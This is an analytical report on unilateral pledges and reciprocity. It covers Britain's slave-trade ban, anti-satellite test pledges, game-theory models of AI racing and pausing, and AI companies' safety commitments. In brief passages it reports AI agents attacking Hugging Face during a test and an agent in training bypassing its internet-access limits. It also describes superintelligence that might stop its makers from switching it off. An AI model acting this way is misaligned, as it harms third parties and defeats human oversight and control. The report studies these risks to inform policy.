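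Many people in Britain expected other nations to follow quickly in ending the slave trade. Denmark had already decided in 1792 to end its own small and unprofitable trade, partly because its government thought that Britain and France would soon stop and then put pressure on smaller countries. The United States banned slave imports from 1808, but for decades did almost nothing to stop slavers from using its flag. Other countries took over much of the business that Britain had left. If they hadn't, the trade would have shrunk by about half. By Kaufmann and Pape's figures, it shrank by only about a third, from 771,000 people in the 1790s to an average of 525,000 per decade between 1811 and 1850.

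These countries continued slave trading because it was profitable, and Britain's departure left them more of the market. Fear of Britain was not their main reason, so British restraint could not reassure them into stopping. Over the next 35 years, sugar production fell by nearly a quarter in the British West Indies and rose by more than 210 per cent in competing slave economies. Slave trading was therefore closer to a strategic substitute, a practice that each party has more reason to continue when another stops.

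Kaufmann and Pape estimate that Britain's campaign against the slave trade cost British society about 1.8 per cent of national income a year for 60 years. For comparison, Norway, the most generous donor of foreign aid between 1975 and 1996, gave 1 per cent. Ships, courts and diplomacy account for only 0.05 percentage points of the British figure. The largest items are the lost slave trade and lower exports to the West Indies. These are harder to measure because merchants could put their money and ships to other uses. About 5,000 British people also died in the campaign. The navy's West Africa Squadron suffered the heaviest losses, mainly from disease.

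Britain's patrols against the slave trade also harmed its security. France and the United States suspected that the patrols were a pretext for controlling the seas. Britain and the United States had a war scare in 1841, and in 1845 French anger forced Britain to suspend an agreement that let each country's navy search the other's merchant ships. Kaufmann and Pape argue that the quarrel with France helped push Britain towards Russia, and that this friendship gave the tsar false confidence before the Crimean War.

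After giving up its own slave trade, Britain spent decades paying or forcing other states to give up theirs. It paid Spain £400,000 under an 1817 treaty, and it also paid Portugal. This resembles the earlier example in which a state that has already stopped must pay its rival to follow. But Spain and Portugal would probably have wanted payment for a joint ban in 1807 too, so it is hard to say how much bargaining power Britain lost by stopping first.

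The later agreements were contracts, because they gave each side rights to check the other. Warships could search suspected slavers, and courts with judges from both countries ruled on the captured ships. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) describes the resulting network, which reached across Europe, the Americas, Africa and the Arab world, as one of the first international treaty regimes. But slavers could evade the treaties by switching to the flag of a country outside the network. The trade ended only when the last big importers closed their markets. France abolished slavery in 1848, Brazil closed its market in 1850 after a short war with Britain, and Cuba did so in 1867 under British pressure. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80 per cent of the trade.

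Britain kept its promise because its reasons for making it did not depend on success abroad. Protestant Dissenters formed the core of the abolitionist movement, and they saw the slave trade as one of the corruptions they wanted to remove from English life. At several points governments needed the Dissenters' political support. Some members of Parliament tried to end the expensive patrols, but Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports a study by Gwee and Tan finding that moral conviction was the main influence on votes to keep the patrols.

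Britain's ban on the slave trade mattered to the people its ships would have carried off, whatever other countries did. But it is mostly evidence against the idea that other countries will follow one that makes a sacrifice. The other slave-trading powers had seen Britain make an enormous one, and most of them stopped only when Britain paid or coerced them.

### A new wave of pledges in space

In April 2022, the United States promised not to carry out destructive anti-satellite tests, and other countries followed. The Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022) reports that Canada joined in May, New Zealand in July, Japan and Germany in September, and Britain and South Korea in October. A later update to the Secure World Foundation's *Multilateral Space Security Initiatives* (2023) records that 38 countries had made the pledge by November 2024.

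Countries then seem to have stopped joining, since the total was still 38 in August 2026. The 38 include all 27 members of the European Union, The Brussels Times reports, so many of the pledges came from governments that often act together. Russia, China and India, the only other countries to have carried out such tests, have not joined. When the UN General Assembly called for similar pledges in December 2022, 155 states voted in favour, but China and Russia voted against and India abstained.

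The United States gave up little by making the pledge, and not only because it had no plans to field a dedicated weapon. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* explains that a missile-defence interceptor can also hit a satellite, which is in some ways the easier target because its path is predictable. A state can therefore practise on missiles or in simulations without scattering debris in orbit. The American military also depends heavily on satellites that debris could destroy. The Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* (2025) reports that the Pentagon strongly supported the pledge, and that the pledge does not prevent the development of anti-satellite weapons or their use in war.

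China and Russia may have stayed out of the pledge partly because it doesn't restrict American missile defences, which both governments regard as a threat to their nuclear forces. The lack of military value doesn't explain their decision, since they could also practise without making debris. The Federation of American Scientists also notes that the American announcement mentioned Chinese and Russian tests but not the United States' own, and argues that such selective blame deepens the divisions.

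Russia had meanwhile promoted its own pledge, made in 2004, not to be the first to put weapons in space. By October 2025, 37 countries had made the same promise, according to the Secure World Foundation, but the United States had not. Its officials could point out that the Soviet Union put more than a dozen weapons into orbit between 1963 and 1982, and that Russia may have tested others since 2017. The two pledges have almost the same number of followers, but neither includes the rival it was mainly meant for.

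The three countries that refused the American pledge say they want a contract. In October 2026 India told the UN that voluntary norms could complement a binding and verifiable agreement but not replace it, according to Business Standard's *Space is for all*. Russia and Belarus called for urgent talks on a treaty the same month, according to Fakti.bg's *Missile race! Russia and Belarus reject weapons in space*. The three countries risk little by saying so while the talks make no progress. *Space security governance* (Raju, 2026) describes decades of deadlock over which weapons to ban and how to verify the ban. The United States rejects Russia and China's draft treaty, partly because it lacks strong means of verification.

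The three largest powers have all continued to develop weapons for use in space. In January 2025 the United States announced a missile-defence system, later named Golden Dome, that is to include interceptors in orbit. In September 2026 it acknowledged that it already has weapons in space. *The U.S. has weapons in space* (Randolph, 2026) reports that they are meant to counter threats from Russia and China. In late October 2026 China tested a weapon designed to strike objects in orbit. CBS News' *Pentagon confirms China tested a space weapon* cites two sources who said that the test created no dangerous debris. If so, China avoided the damage that the American pledge is meant to prevent while improving the kind of weapon that the pledge does not restrict.

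### How much the cases prove

Taken together, the eight cases are less encouraging than the best known of them.

| First step | Loss to the state that went first | Whether its main rivals followed |
|---|---|---|
| Britain ends its slave trade, 1807 | Large, mostly commercial | Mostly under payment or force |
| Britain trims its battleship programme, 1906 | Small | No |
| Soviet Union pauses nuclear tests, 1958 | Small | After seven months, until 1961 |
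| United States renounces atmospheric tests, 1963 | Small | Yes |
| United States gives up biological weapons, 1969 | Small | In public, but not in secret |
| Soviet Union pauses nuclear tests, 1985 | Small | No |
| United States withdraws short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | Small | Yes, without verification |
| United States renounces destructive anti-satellite tests, 2022 | Small | No |

In seven of the eight cases, the state gave up something it had little use for, could replace, or could quickly resume. The record therefore provides almost no evidence about what happens when a state gives up a weapon it needs. Britain's abolition of its slave trade is the only expensive case, and it harmed the country's wealth more than its safety.

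The small losses also make the successes weaker evidence that one side's restraint caused the other's. In 1963 and 1991 both sides had come to see the practice as dangerous or not worth much, for largely the same reasons. This made the rival more likely to follow a pledge, but also more likely to stop without one. A government that assumes it persuaded every rival that stopped will therefore overestimate the value of its own pledge.

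Successes are also easier to remember than failures. Suppose states had made 20 such gestures and rivals had followed five of them. If historians wrote about four of the five successes but only three of the 15 failures, a reader would find a success rate of four in seven, when the true rate was one in four. The 1963 speech is famous because a treaty followed, while few people outside the field have heard of the battleship Britain chose not to build. The record may also be biased in the other direction, because rivals who quietly avoid starting an arms race leave historians little to write about.

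A pledge is at least easier to keep when a state directly gives up little by keeping it. The United States kept its promises on atmospheric tests and biological weapons for decades, though treaties also bound it from 1963 and 1975 respectively. The worst breaches came from parties that had promised restraint in return for the same from others and then secretly prepared to break their word, as the Soviet Union did before September 1961 and again under the Biological Weapons Convention. Neither arrangement had inspectors, so these failures are evidence against relying on any unverified promise, including a treaty.

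## What models of an AI race say about pledges and agreements

A state or company racing to build advanced AI may endanger itself as much as others, because it could lose control of what it builds, whereas a state that keeps a dangerous weapon mostly endangers other people. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, might pursue goals its makers never intended and stop them from switching it off. In a 2023 survey they cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

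The race may also have only one winner. AI systems already help build their successors, so a small lead could grow quickly, and some analysts think the first state to reach superintelligence could disarm its rivals. Others doubt this. The political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear powers could protect their weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Spies might also soon erase any lead. Progress is harder for inspectors to observe than the number of missiles, because the available tests measure an AI system's abilities only roughly.

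In the decision rule, the danger from a state's own AI raises its direct benefit from stopping (d), while the fear of coming second raises the security lost (L). In the original example, L was 6, d was 1 and the gain from others' restraint (G) was 10, so the chance that others would follow (p) had to exceed 0.31. Suppose racing also carries a one in ten chance of a disaster that the state counts as a loss of 40. Stopping then avoids an expected loss of 4, which raises d to 5 and lowers the threshold to 0.06. But if the state also thinks coming second would be ruinous and sets L at 60, the threshold rises to 0.79.

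### Why racers cut corners

Later models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In that paper's model, several teams compete to build the first superintelligence, and each chooses how much care to take, knowing that care will slow it down. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues explain in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that competition leads the teams to skimp on safety, and that knowing more about each other's progress can make a disaster more likely.

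A simplified version with two teams shows how this happens. Each team's care is a number between 0 and 1, equal to the chance that its AI will be safe if it wins. Each team's score is its ability minus its care, and the higher score wins. The leader's ability is 0.1 higher than the laggard's. If the winner's AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0.5. If there is a disaster, both get 0.

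If the leader takes 0.3 of care, the laggard can win by taking slightly less than 0.2. Winning is then worth almost 0.2 to the laggard and losing only 0.15, so it overtakes. If the leader takes 0.2, the laggard would have to take less than 0.1 to win, and it gets 0.1 by losing, so it stays behind. The leader can therefore take at most 0.2 of care without being overtaken, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.4, it could take 0.8.

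Teams that don't know how close their rivals are can't calculate as precisely how much care they have to sacrifice. This complicates verification, because an inspector who confirms that a rival has paused may also reveal that the rival is only slightly behind. If the pause then fails, both sides will race harder than before.

### Sanctions on everyone, or only on those who break a promise

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways of punishing developers that take risks. Two developers race for a prize of 10,000 over an average of 100 rounds. Each either follows or ignores safety precautions for the whole race. Ignoring them makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, but a disaster may then destroy everything it has gained. The table shows each developer's average result per round, leaving out small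 earnings along the way.

| Risk of disaster | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 60 | 120 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 7.5 | 15 | 0 |

At a risk of 0.6 this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 0.2 both developers earn more if both take the risk, and at 0.9 neither wants to be unsafe if the other is safe. If s is the speed of an unsafe developer, both earn more by being unsafe together when the risk is below 1 − 1/s, which is 0.33 here. Han and colleagues simulate 100 developers that tend to copy whoever earns more, and these developers settle on safety when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s), which is 0.78 here. When the risk is between 0.33 and 0.78, developers would earn more if they were all safe, but they don't settle on safety by themselves.

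Punishing every unsafe developer can solve the problem at middle levels of risk, but if the punishment is easy to impose and effective, it also suppresses risks that both developers would be better off taking. Alternatively, two developers can agree to act safely, and only one that signs and then cheats is punished. At middle levels of risk, the best strategy is to sign, then act safely if the other developer also signs and unsafely if it refuses. At a risk of 0.6, a developer that refuses therefore gets a payoff of 30 instead of 50. At 0.2, two that refuse get 60 each, so neither needs to sign. The scheme works well for the developers at every level of risk, even if no regulator knows the risk.

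These commitments are contracts in this report's sense. But when the risk is high, developers that act safely without signing anything do best, so unconditional restraint is enough. Contracts also need effective punishment. A full sanction cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, but some cheats survive if punishing them slows the punisher by the same amount.

The argument for leaving refusers alone depends on the assumption that a disaster harms only the developer that causes it. At a risk of 0.2, two unsafe developers together gain 20 more per round than two safe ones. If their unsafe development caused everyone else more than 20 in expected harm per round, the freedom to refuse would let them gain by doing greater harm to others.

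### When a state would pause for its own sake

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a disaster harms everyone, whoever causes it. Two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that pauses keeps developing AI, but slowly and with complete safety, so it can still win. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, which does harm C to both states. Armstrong and colleagues treated a disaster as no worse than defeat by a bitter enemy, but Roussel and colleagues let C be much larger than anything a state could win.

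The following figures come from applying Roussel and colleagues' formulas to two equally capable states when the winner takes everything (W = 1).

| Cost of losing control (C) | Both pause | This state races, rival pauses | This state pauses, rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

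The same two states are in a prisoner's dilemma if C is 1, an assurance game if C is 5 and dominant restraint if C is 10. Let R be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, s the chance that a racer's AI is safe (0.85) and σ the uncertainty about who will win (0.1 here). Racing against a state that pauses multiplies the racer's odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ. A state prefers to pause if its rival pauses when

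C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))R / (1 − s) − 1,

and prefers to pause even if its rival races when

C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)R / (1 − s) − 1.

For equal states these thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. They differ so much because pausing alone does little to reduce the danger. The chance of disaster is 15 per cent if both race, and only falls to about 12 per cent if one pauses, because the other then wins 82 per cent of the time. Even if a state's own AI is as dangerous to it as its rival's, d is small as long as the rival is likely to build the same thing.

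A pledge can still be worthwhile. If C is 5 and the rival would never stop first, a state is 0.11 worse off pausing alone than in a mutual race, and 0.83 better off if both pause. The pledge is then worthwhile if p exceeds about 0.11. If C is 1, p has to exceed 0.49, and the rival would do better by racing, regardless of what this state had pledged.

Unequal states become willing to pause at different values of C. Suppose the frontrunner would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice. It then prefers to pause, whatever the laggard does, when C is above about 1.4, but the laggard joins it only when C is above 3.6. Between these values the laggard exploits the pause, like the outsider in Zagare's three-state game. Above 3.6, the frontrunner can pledge without conditions and expect the laggard to follow, because the danger outweighs even a real chance for the laggard to overtake.

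Governments act on the C they perceive, and Roussel and colleagues argue that this perceived C is rising. They cite experts' warnings, opinion polls, and the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up since 2023. This is weak evidence about the thresholds, because a government can worry about AI and still care more about winning. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has announced that it intends to pursue "global AI dominance" and has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be safe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* has seven authors, two of whom work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium, though readers can check the paper's mathematics.

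### Promising not to use a lead

A state has less to fear from losing the race if it can trust the winner. Between equal states, lowering W from 1 to 0.7 reduces the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9. A leading state might therefore make restraint easier for its rivals by promising not to use its AI against them.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask whether the United States could credibly promise restraint in how it uses AI. They consider a scenario in which it acquires AI powerful enough to threaten other countries' survival. A rival that expects this may attack first, so the United States would benefit from reassuring it. Unlike a pause, this kind of restraint lets a state keep building AI.

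In Kydd's model, a state can show that it is peaceful by making a sacrifice that a hostile state would refuse to make. But suppose that avoiding an attack is worth 10 to a peaceful United States and 100 to an aggressive one, which would go on to dominate its rivals. The aggressive one would make any sacrifice that the peaceful one would, so the sacrifice wouldn't show which kind of state had made it. Even an honest promise may not last, since another government may take office or the same one may change its aims once nobody can resist it.

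Patell and Guest think it is more promising to make betrayal expensive. The United States could put assets in escrow, which it would lose if it broke its word. The deposit would have to be worth more than an aggressive government could gain by domination, and possibly no country could afford that much. Damage to a state's reputation would be a weaker deterrent, because a state that no longer needed other countries could ignore their opinion.

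The United States could also build AI systems that cannot help attack other countries or that refuse to. Developers can't yet make refusals reliable, and an AI that is good at science in general could help invent weapons. The restriction would also have to carry over to every later system the AI helped build. A rival would need to verify that the systems it knew about were harmless and that the United States was not hiding other powerful ones. To rule out hidden systems, it might have to track most of the large US data centres.

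But partial reassurance may be enough. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 0.5 chance that AI could give a country such dominance, a 0.6 chance that the United States would get there first and a 0.5 chance that it would abuse its power. Multiplied together, these give an overall danger of 0.15. If the rival would attack only when the danger was above 0.1, lowering its estimate of the chance of abuse to 0.3 would prevent an attack. If the rival were certain about the first two, that estimate would have to fall to 0.1. Patell and Guest accordingly find that restraint is difficult to demonstrate when American dominance is certain, and more feasible under realistic uncertainty.

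### Checking a pause as computing power grows

*Plan A*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes how the United States and China might verify a pause in AI development. Each country would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers would train AI only in audited facilities. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how long such an agreement could last.

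In Gan's model, a follower six months behind a leader advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up the leader's ideas, which at first account for 81 per cent of its progress. If the leader halts, the follower has fewer and fewer ideas left to pick up, so it takes 12 months to catch up instead of six. The leader can therefore pause alone for up to a year without falling behind.

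If both programmes race, the chance of catastrophe in this scenario is 80 per cent. It falls to 29 per cent if the leader pauses alone for 12 months and works on safety, and to 27 per cent if both pause. These figures, in which a pledge does nearly as well as a contract, assume that whoever finishes first can end the danger from the other's AI. If both programmes instead run to completion, the chance is 99 per cent when both race and 94 per cent after the leader's pause. Some unilateral rules increase the risk. A limit on the leader's monthly risk raises the total from 80 to 97 per cent, because it slows the leader at the end, when the follower can catch up with an equally powerful and less safe system.

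A longer pause needs both countries. In Gan's agreement game, each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if it isn't caught in time, while its rival gets 0.6. If it is caught, the rival resumes and both get 1. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of catching it in time reaches 32 per cent, which is a modest standard because most cheating would still succeed.

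Monitoring becomes more expensive the longer the pause lasts, because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months even while AI development stands still. A secret programme launched later starts with more chips, so it catches up with the paused leader sooner and inspectors have less time to find it.

| Months since the pause began | Months the follower needs to catch up | Payoff from pausing, after the cost of monitoring |
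|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

In this model, racing is worth 1, so both countries would stop maintaining the agreement after about 19 months, even though the gap between them has not changed. Halving the cost of monitoring would keep it going until at least month 31.8. If both countries also did the same amount of safety research during a pause and let each other verify it, the pause would be worth more to them and could last until month 25.5. The window for an agreement would stop shrinking if the agreement also froze the number of chips.

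Similar rivals have less time to start an agreement. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too soon for an agreement to start at Gan's baseline cost of monitoring. That cost includes only the money and effort spent on monitoring. The true cost may be higher, because inspections can expose secrets that a rival could use.

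Fear of its own AI makes a state willing to stop alone, but it also makes the state less able to enforce an agreement. The agreement holds only if a state that catches its rival cheating would resume development. If racing carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, the leading state would rather keep waiting, so its rival can cheat without fear of a response. In Gan's example, the threat to resume becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made racing less deadly, and by month 10.4 monitoring has become too expensive.

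### Whether China would match American restraint

Opponents of an American pause expect China to exploit it. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which argues that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Its evidence is that in September 2025 Eddie Wu, head of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

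Rendall and colleagues reply that China does not yet seem to be racing to superintelligence. It has not imposed the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and its leaders don't talk publicly as if they were trying to get there first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", many of them in the technology industry. Rendall and colleagues also warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way.

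Neither side's evidence shows how the Chinese government would respond to a pause. Alibaba's plan shows that a large company wants to build superintelligence, but not whether Beijing would restrain it if the United States restrained its own companies. Beijing's public silence is also weak evidence, because a government that hoped to catch up would have good reason to keep quiet. Overall, the evidence gives more reason to doubt that China is in an all-out race than to believe it would match American restraint.

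It also fits a third possibility, that China would ignore a pause and keep developing AI for its own economic reasons. In that case, the United States should pledge only if the direct benefit to itself outweighed what it stood to lose. But if Rendall and colleagues are right that American racing provokes China, a pledge would make Chinese restraint more likely.

How fast China could exploit a pause depends partly on how much it learns from American developers. Gan's model has a generic leader and follower, but if they represent the United States and China, an American pause would slow Chinese progress even if China did not pause. A simpler version of the calculation puts the share of the follower's progress that comes from the leader at 58 to 94 per cent, depending on whether the follower is eight months behind or four.

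Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that the danger of AI is a reason to race. He wants the United States to build a large lead and then give up part of it to work on safety. In effect he recommends a trial pledge that only a country well ahead could risk, and Gan's 12-month unilateral pause shows what such a lead might make possible. Rendall and colleagues object that China might attack before the United States got that far, and that an American government that had won the race might not want to use its lead for safety.

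They propose a step that depends much less on China's intentions. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has reason to share what it learns about making AI safe. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety methods does little harm to security unless those methods also make AI more capable, and it brings some benefit even if China offers nothing in return.

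### Numbers that nobody has measured

The models give exact thresholds and dates, but these can move a long way when one assumption changes.

| Assumption | Result with the original value | Result with a different value |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about who will win (Roussel and colleagues) | At 0.1, equal states pause alone if C is above 8.9 | At 0.2, they do so if C is above 2.2 |
| Risk of disaster from racing (Roussel and colleagues) | At 15 per cent, they pause alone if C is above 8.9 | At 5 per cent, they do so if C is above 5.2 |
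| Speed gained by ignoring safety (Han and colleagues) | At 1.5 times, racers gain from recklessness if the risk is below 0.33 | At 3 times, they gain if it is below 0.67 |
| Growth of computing power (Gan) | Doubling every six months, an agreement lasts 18.9 months | Doubling every three months, it lasts 10.9 months |
| Cost of monitoring (Gan) | At the baseline, an agreement lasts 18.9 months | At twice the baseline, it never starts |

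Roussel and colleagues get the strange result that a lower risk of disaster makes states more willing to pause alone because they use one number for both the danger of racing and the speed it brings. In their model, a safer race is also a slower one, so a pausing state falls less far behind. Nobody has shown that danger and speed are linked in this way. The 15 per cent figure comes from surveys of researchers' opinions, and the chances of catastrophe in Gan's model are based on judgments by the AI Futures Project. Gan also chose, without evidence, how much each country values survival and control.

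Gan's breakout is also dangerous only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. In the main example, the follower could cheat throughout a three-year pause and overtake the leader's frozen level, but the leader would still finish first after restarting. If only the final winner matters, cheating gives the follower no decisive advantage, and the 19-month limit no longer applies.

The directions of these effects are more reliable than their sizes. Restraint is harder when second place is worse, and inspectors have less time when a secret programme can use more chips. But none of the models measures p. Roussel and colleagues work out what a rival will do from the values they assign to it, and in Gan's model the follower keeps racing when the leader pauses alone. A government would have to know how much China fears losing control of AI, and how much it fears coming second, to predict China's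 response from either model.

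## Pledges of restraint by AI companies

AI companies have been making promises of restraint since 2023. Their rivals' responses are some evidence about the chance of following (p), which none of the race models measures. Most of the promises came from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT. Both are American companies competing to build advanced AI, which they say could be catastrophic.

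### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which it presented as a public commitment to managing catastrophic risks, such as an AI model directly causing thousands of deaths (Anthropic, 2023). The policy required stronger safeguards as the company's models became more capable. In announcing the policy, Anthropic wrote that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

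This promise depended on facts about Anthropic's own models and safeguards, and generally not on what other companies did, so it was close to unconditional. But the policy allowed looser limits in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. The second version, of October 2024, added that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

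OpenAI published a similar policy three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Such a policy restricts a company very little until one of its models comes close to a threshold, so this shows only that rivals will copy a promise that demands little of them at the time.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a third version, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a comprehensive rewrite, with published safety goals and regular reports on the risks from its models. The company no longer promised to pause whenever its safeguards fell short. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In April the company clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, but it did not commit to doing so. The version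 that took effect in July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

The reasons for the change resemble the case for a contract. If careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the others can no longer study the most advanced models. Defenders of the change added that the original plan had relied on governments to turn such policies into law, and that governments had shown much less interest than the policy's designers had hoped. They also pointed out that some early proposals for such policies had included an escape clause in case a less careful rival was about to build something more capable.

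Critics replied that Anthropic had presented the promise as unconditional and later made it conditional. Some recalled employees saying that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out, and said people had chosen jobs because of it. If Anthropic had meant to pause only when others did, it could have said so in 2023. One commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, a post on the forum LessWrong, thought people were wrong to read the policy as a claim that Anthropic would stop until its safeguards were good enough.

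The critics seem right about the wording. The exceptions of 2023 and 2024 covered unusual situations, and few readers would have inferred from them that Anthropic would carry on whenever its lead was small, which is normal in this race. But the decision rule also predicts the revision. The security lost by pausing (L) was hypothetical in 2023 and large by 2026, while the chance that others would follow had not obviously grown. The International Court of Justice could hold France to a public promise, but it is much harder to hold a company to a policy it has reserved the right to rewrite.

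### The employees' statement

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI research deliberately. It says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI; and a senior executive of Google DeepMind.

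The month before, both companies had taken similar positions. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* (2026) reports that Anthropic called for the option to pause and that, a few days later, OpenAI proposed an international organisation able to slow development when needed.

Such statements are weak evidence of what the companies would do. A company would sign in an assurance game because it wanted everyone to slow down, and in a prisoner's dilemma because it wanted its rivals to slow down. Signing is easy in both cases. But if the problem is mostly that the companies doubt each other, even statements that are easy to make can help. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave this as his reason for signing. He wrote that the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary, and that he would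 like companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved.

### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September Amodei proposed a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was that during a test in July, a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

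The plan has three steps. First, each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so they can report incidents and check whether the company keeps its commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever other companies did, and Amodei left the limits on progress to the second and third steps.

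This was a sensible way to divide the plan between a pledge and a contract. Letting evaluators in does not slow a company much, so L is small, and a contract on the pace of progress would need a way like this to check compliance. Anthropic could also still offer to slow down in later talks. A company that slowed first would have had less to offer, as Hoel warned about early cuts in pollution.

OpenAI matched the promise within days, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). But it was already moving in that direction. Exame's *Sam Altman diz a funcionários que a OpenAI está aberta a desacelerar* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff earlier that week that the company might adjust its pace, possibly together with other laboratories, though he acknowledged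 that some of them might refuse. As with the withdrawal of short-range nuclear weapons in 1991, the rival might have acted anyway, but the offer probably affected how and when it responded.

The companies have carried out part of the promise. Anthropic agreed in October to an assessment by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies are not giving evaluators the full access an employee has, because they want to protect their intellectual property and the arrangement is expensive and annoying. States have the same difficulty with weapons inspectors. An evaluator who worked inside both companies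 could learn secrets from each that the other would pay a great deal to know.

### Pauses after incidents

OpenAI paused some of its work in the summer and autumn of 2026. Inc. Russia reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, the company paused training of one of the models involved. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for good results) for models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

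These pauses differ from the pledge Anthropic made about evaluators, because a company whose agents are breaking into other people's computers has strong reasons to stop them even if no rival follows. Suppose L is 6 and the direct benefit (d) is normally 1, but an incident raises d to 8 until the company fixes the fault. The company will stop at once, at any value of p, and start again when d falls back to 1. A rival therefore learns very little from the pause about whether the company would accept a loss for the sake of common restraint.

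The rival may still learn something about the danger. OpenAI had seen its own agents' behaviour directly, so its decision to halt expensive work was more convincing than a warning. The informed leader's extra effort in Hermalin's model is convincing for the same reason. Amodei wrote that every leading company should act as if the incident had happened to it, and he named the incident as one of two things that had persuaded him the industry must slow down. If his account is accurate, the incident at OpenAI changed Anthropic's position more than any promise had.

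### The announcements of 30 November

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), sets out principles for legislation and lists what Anthropic had done on its own. The company had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay was mainly meant to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment, or how well it pursues the goals its makers intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

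He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead, six weeks would be nearly half its lead. The true loss was probably smaller, because smaller-scale research continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The delay also had direct benefits, because Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to security and safety work and fixed more than 18,000 security problems. Reducing the risk that its most valuable product is stolen could be worth six weeks to a company, even if no rival followed.

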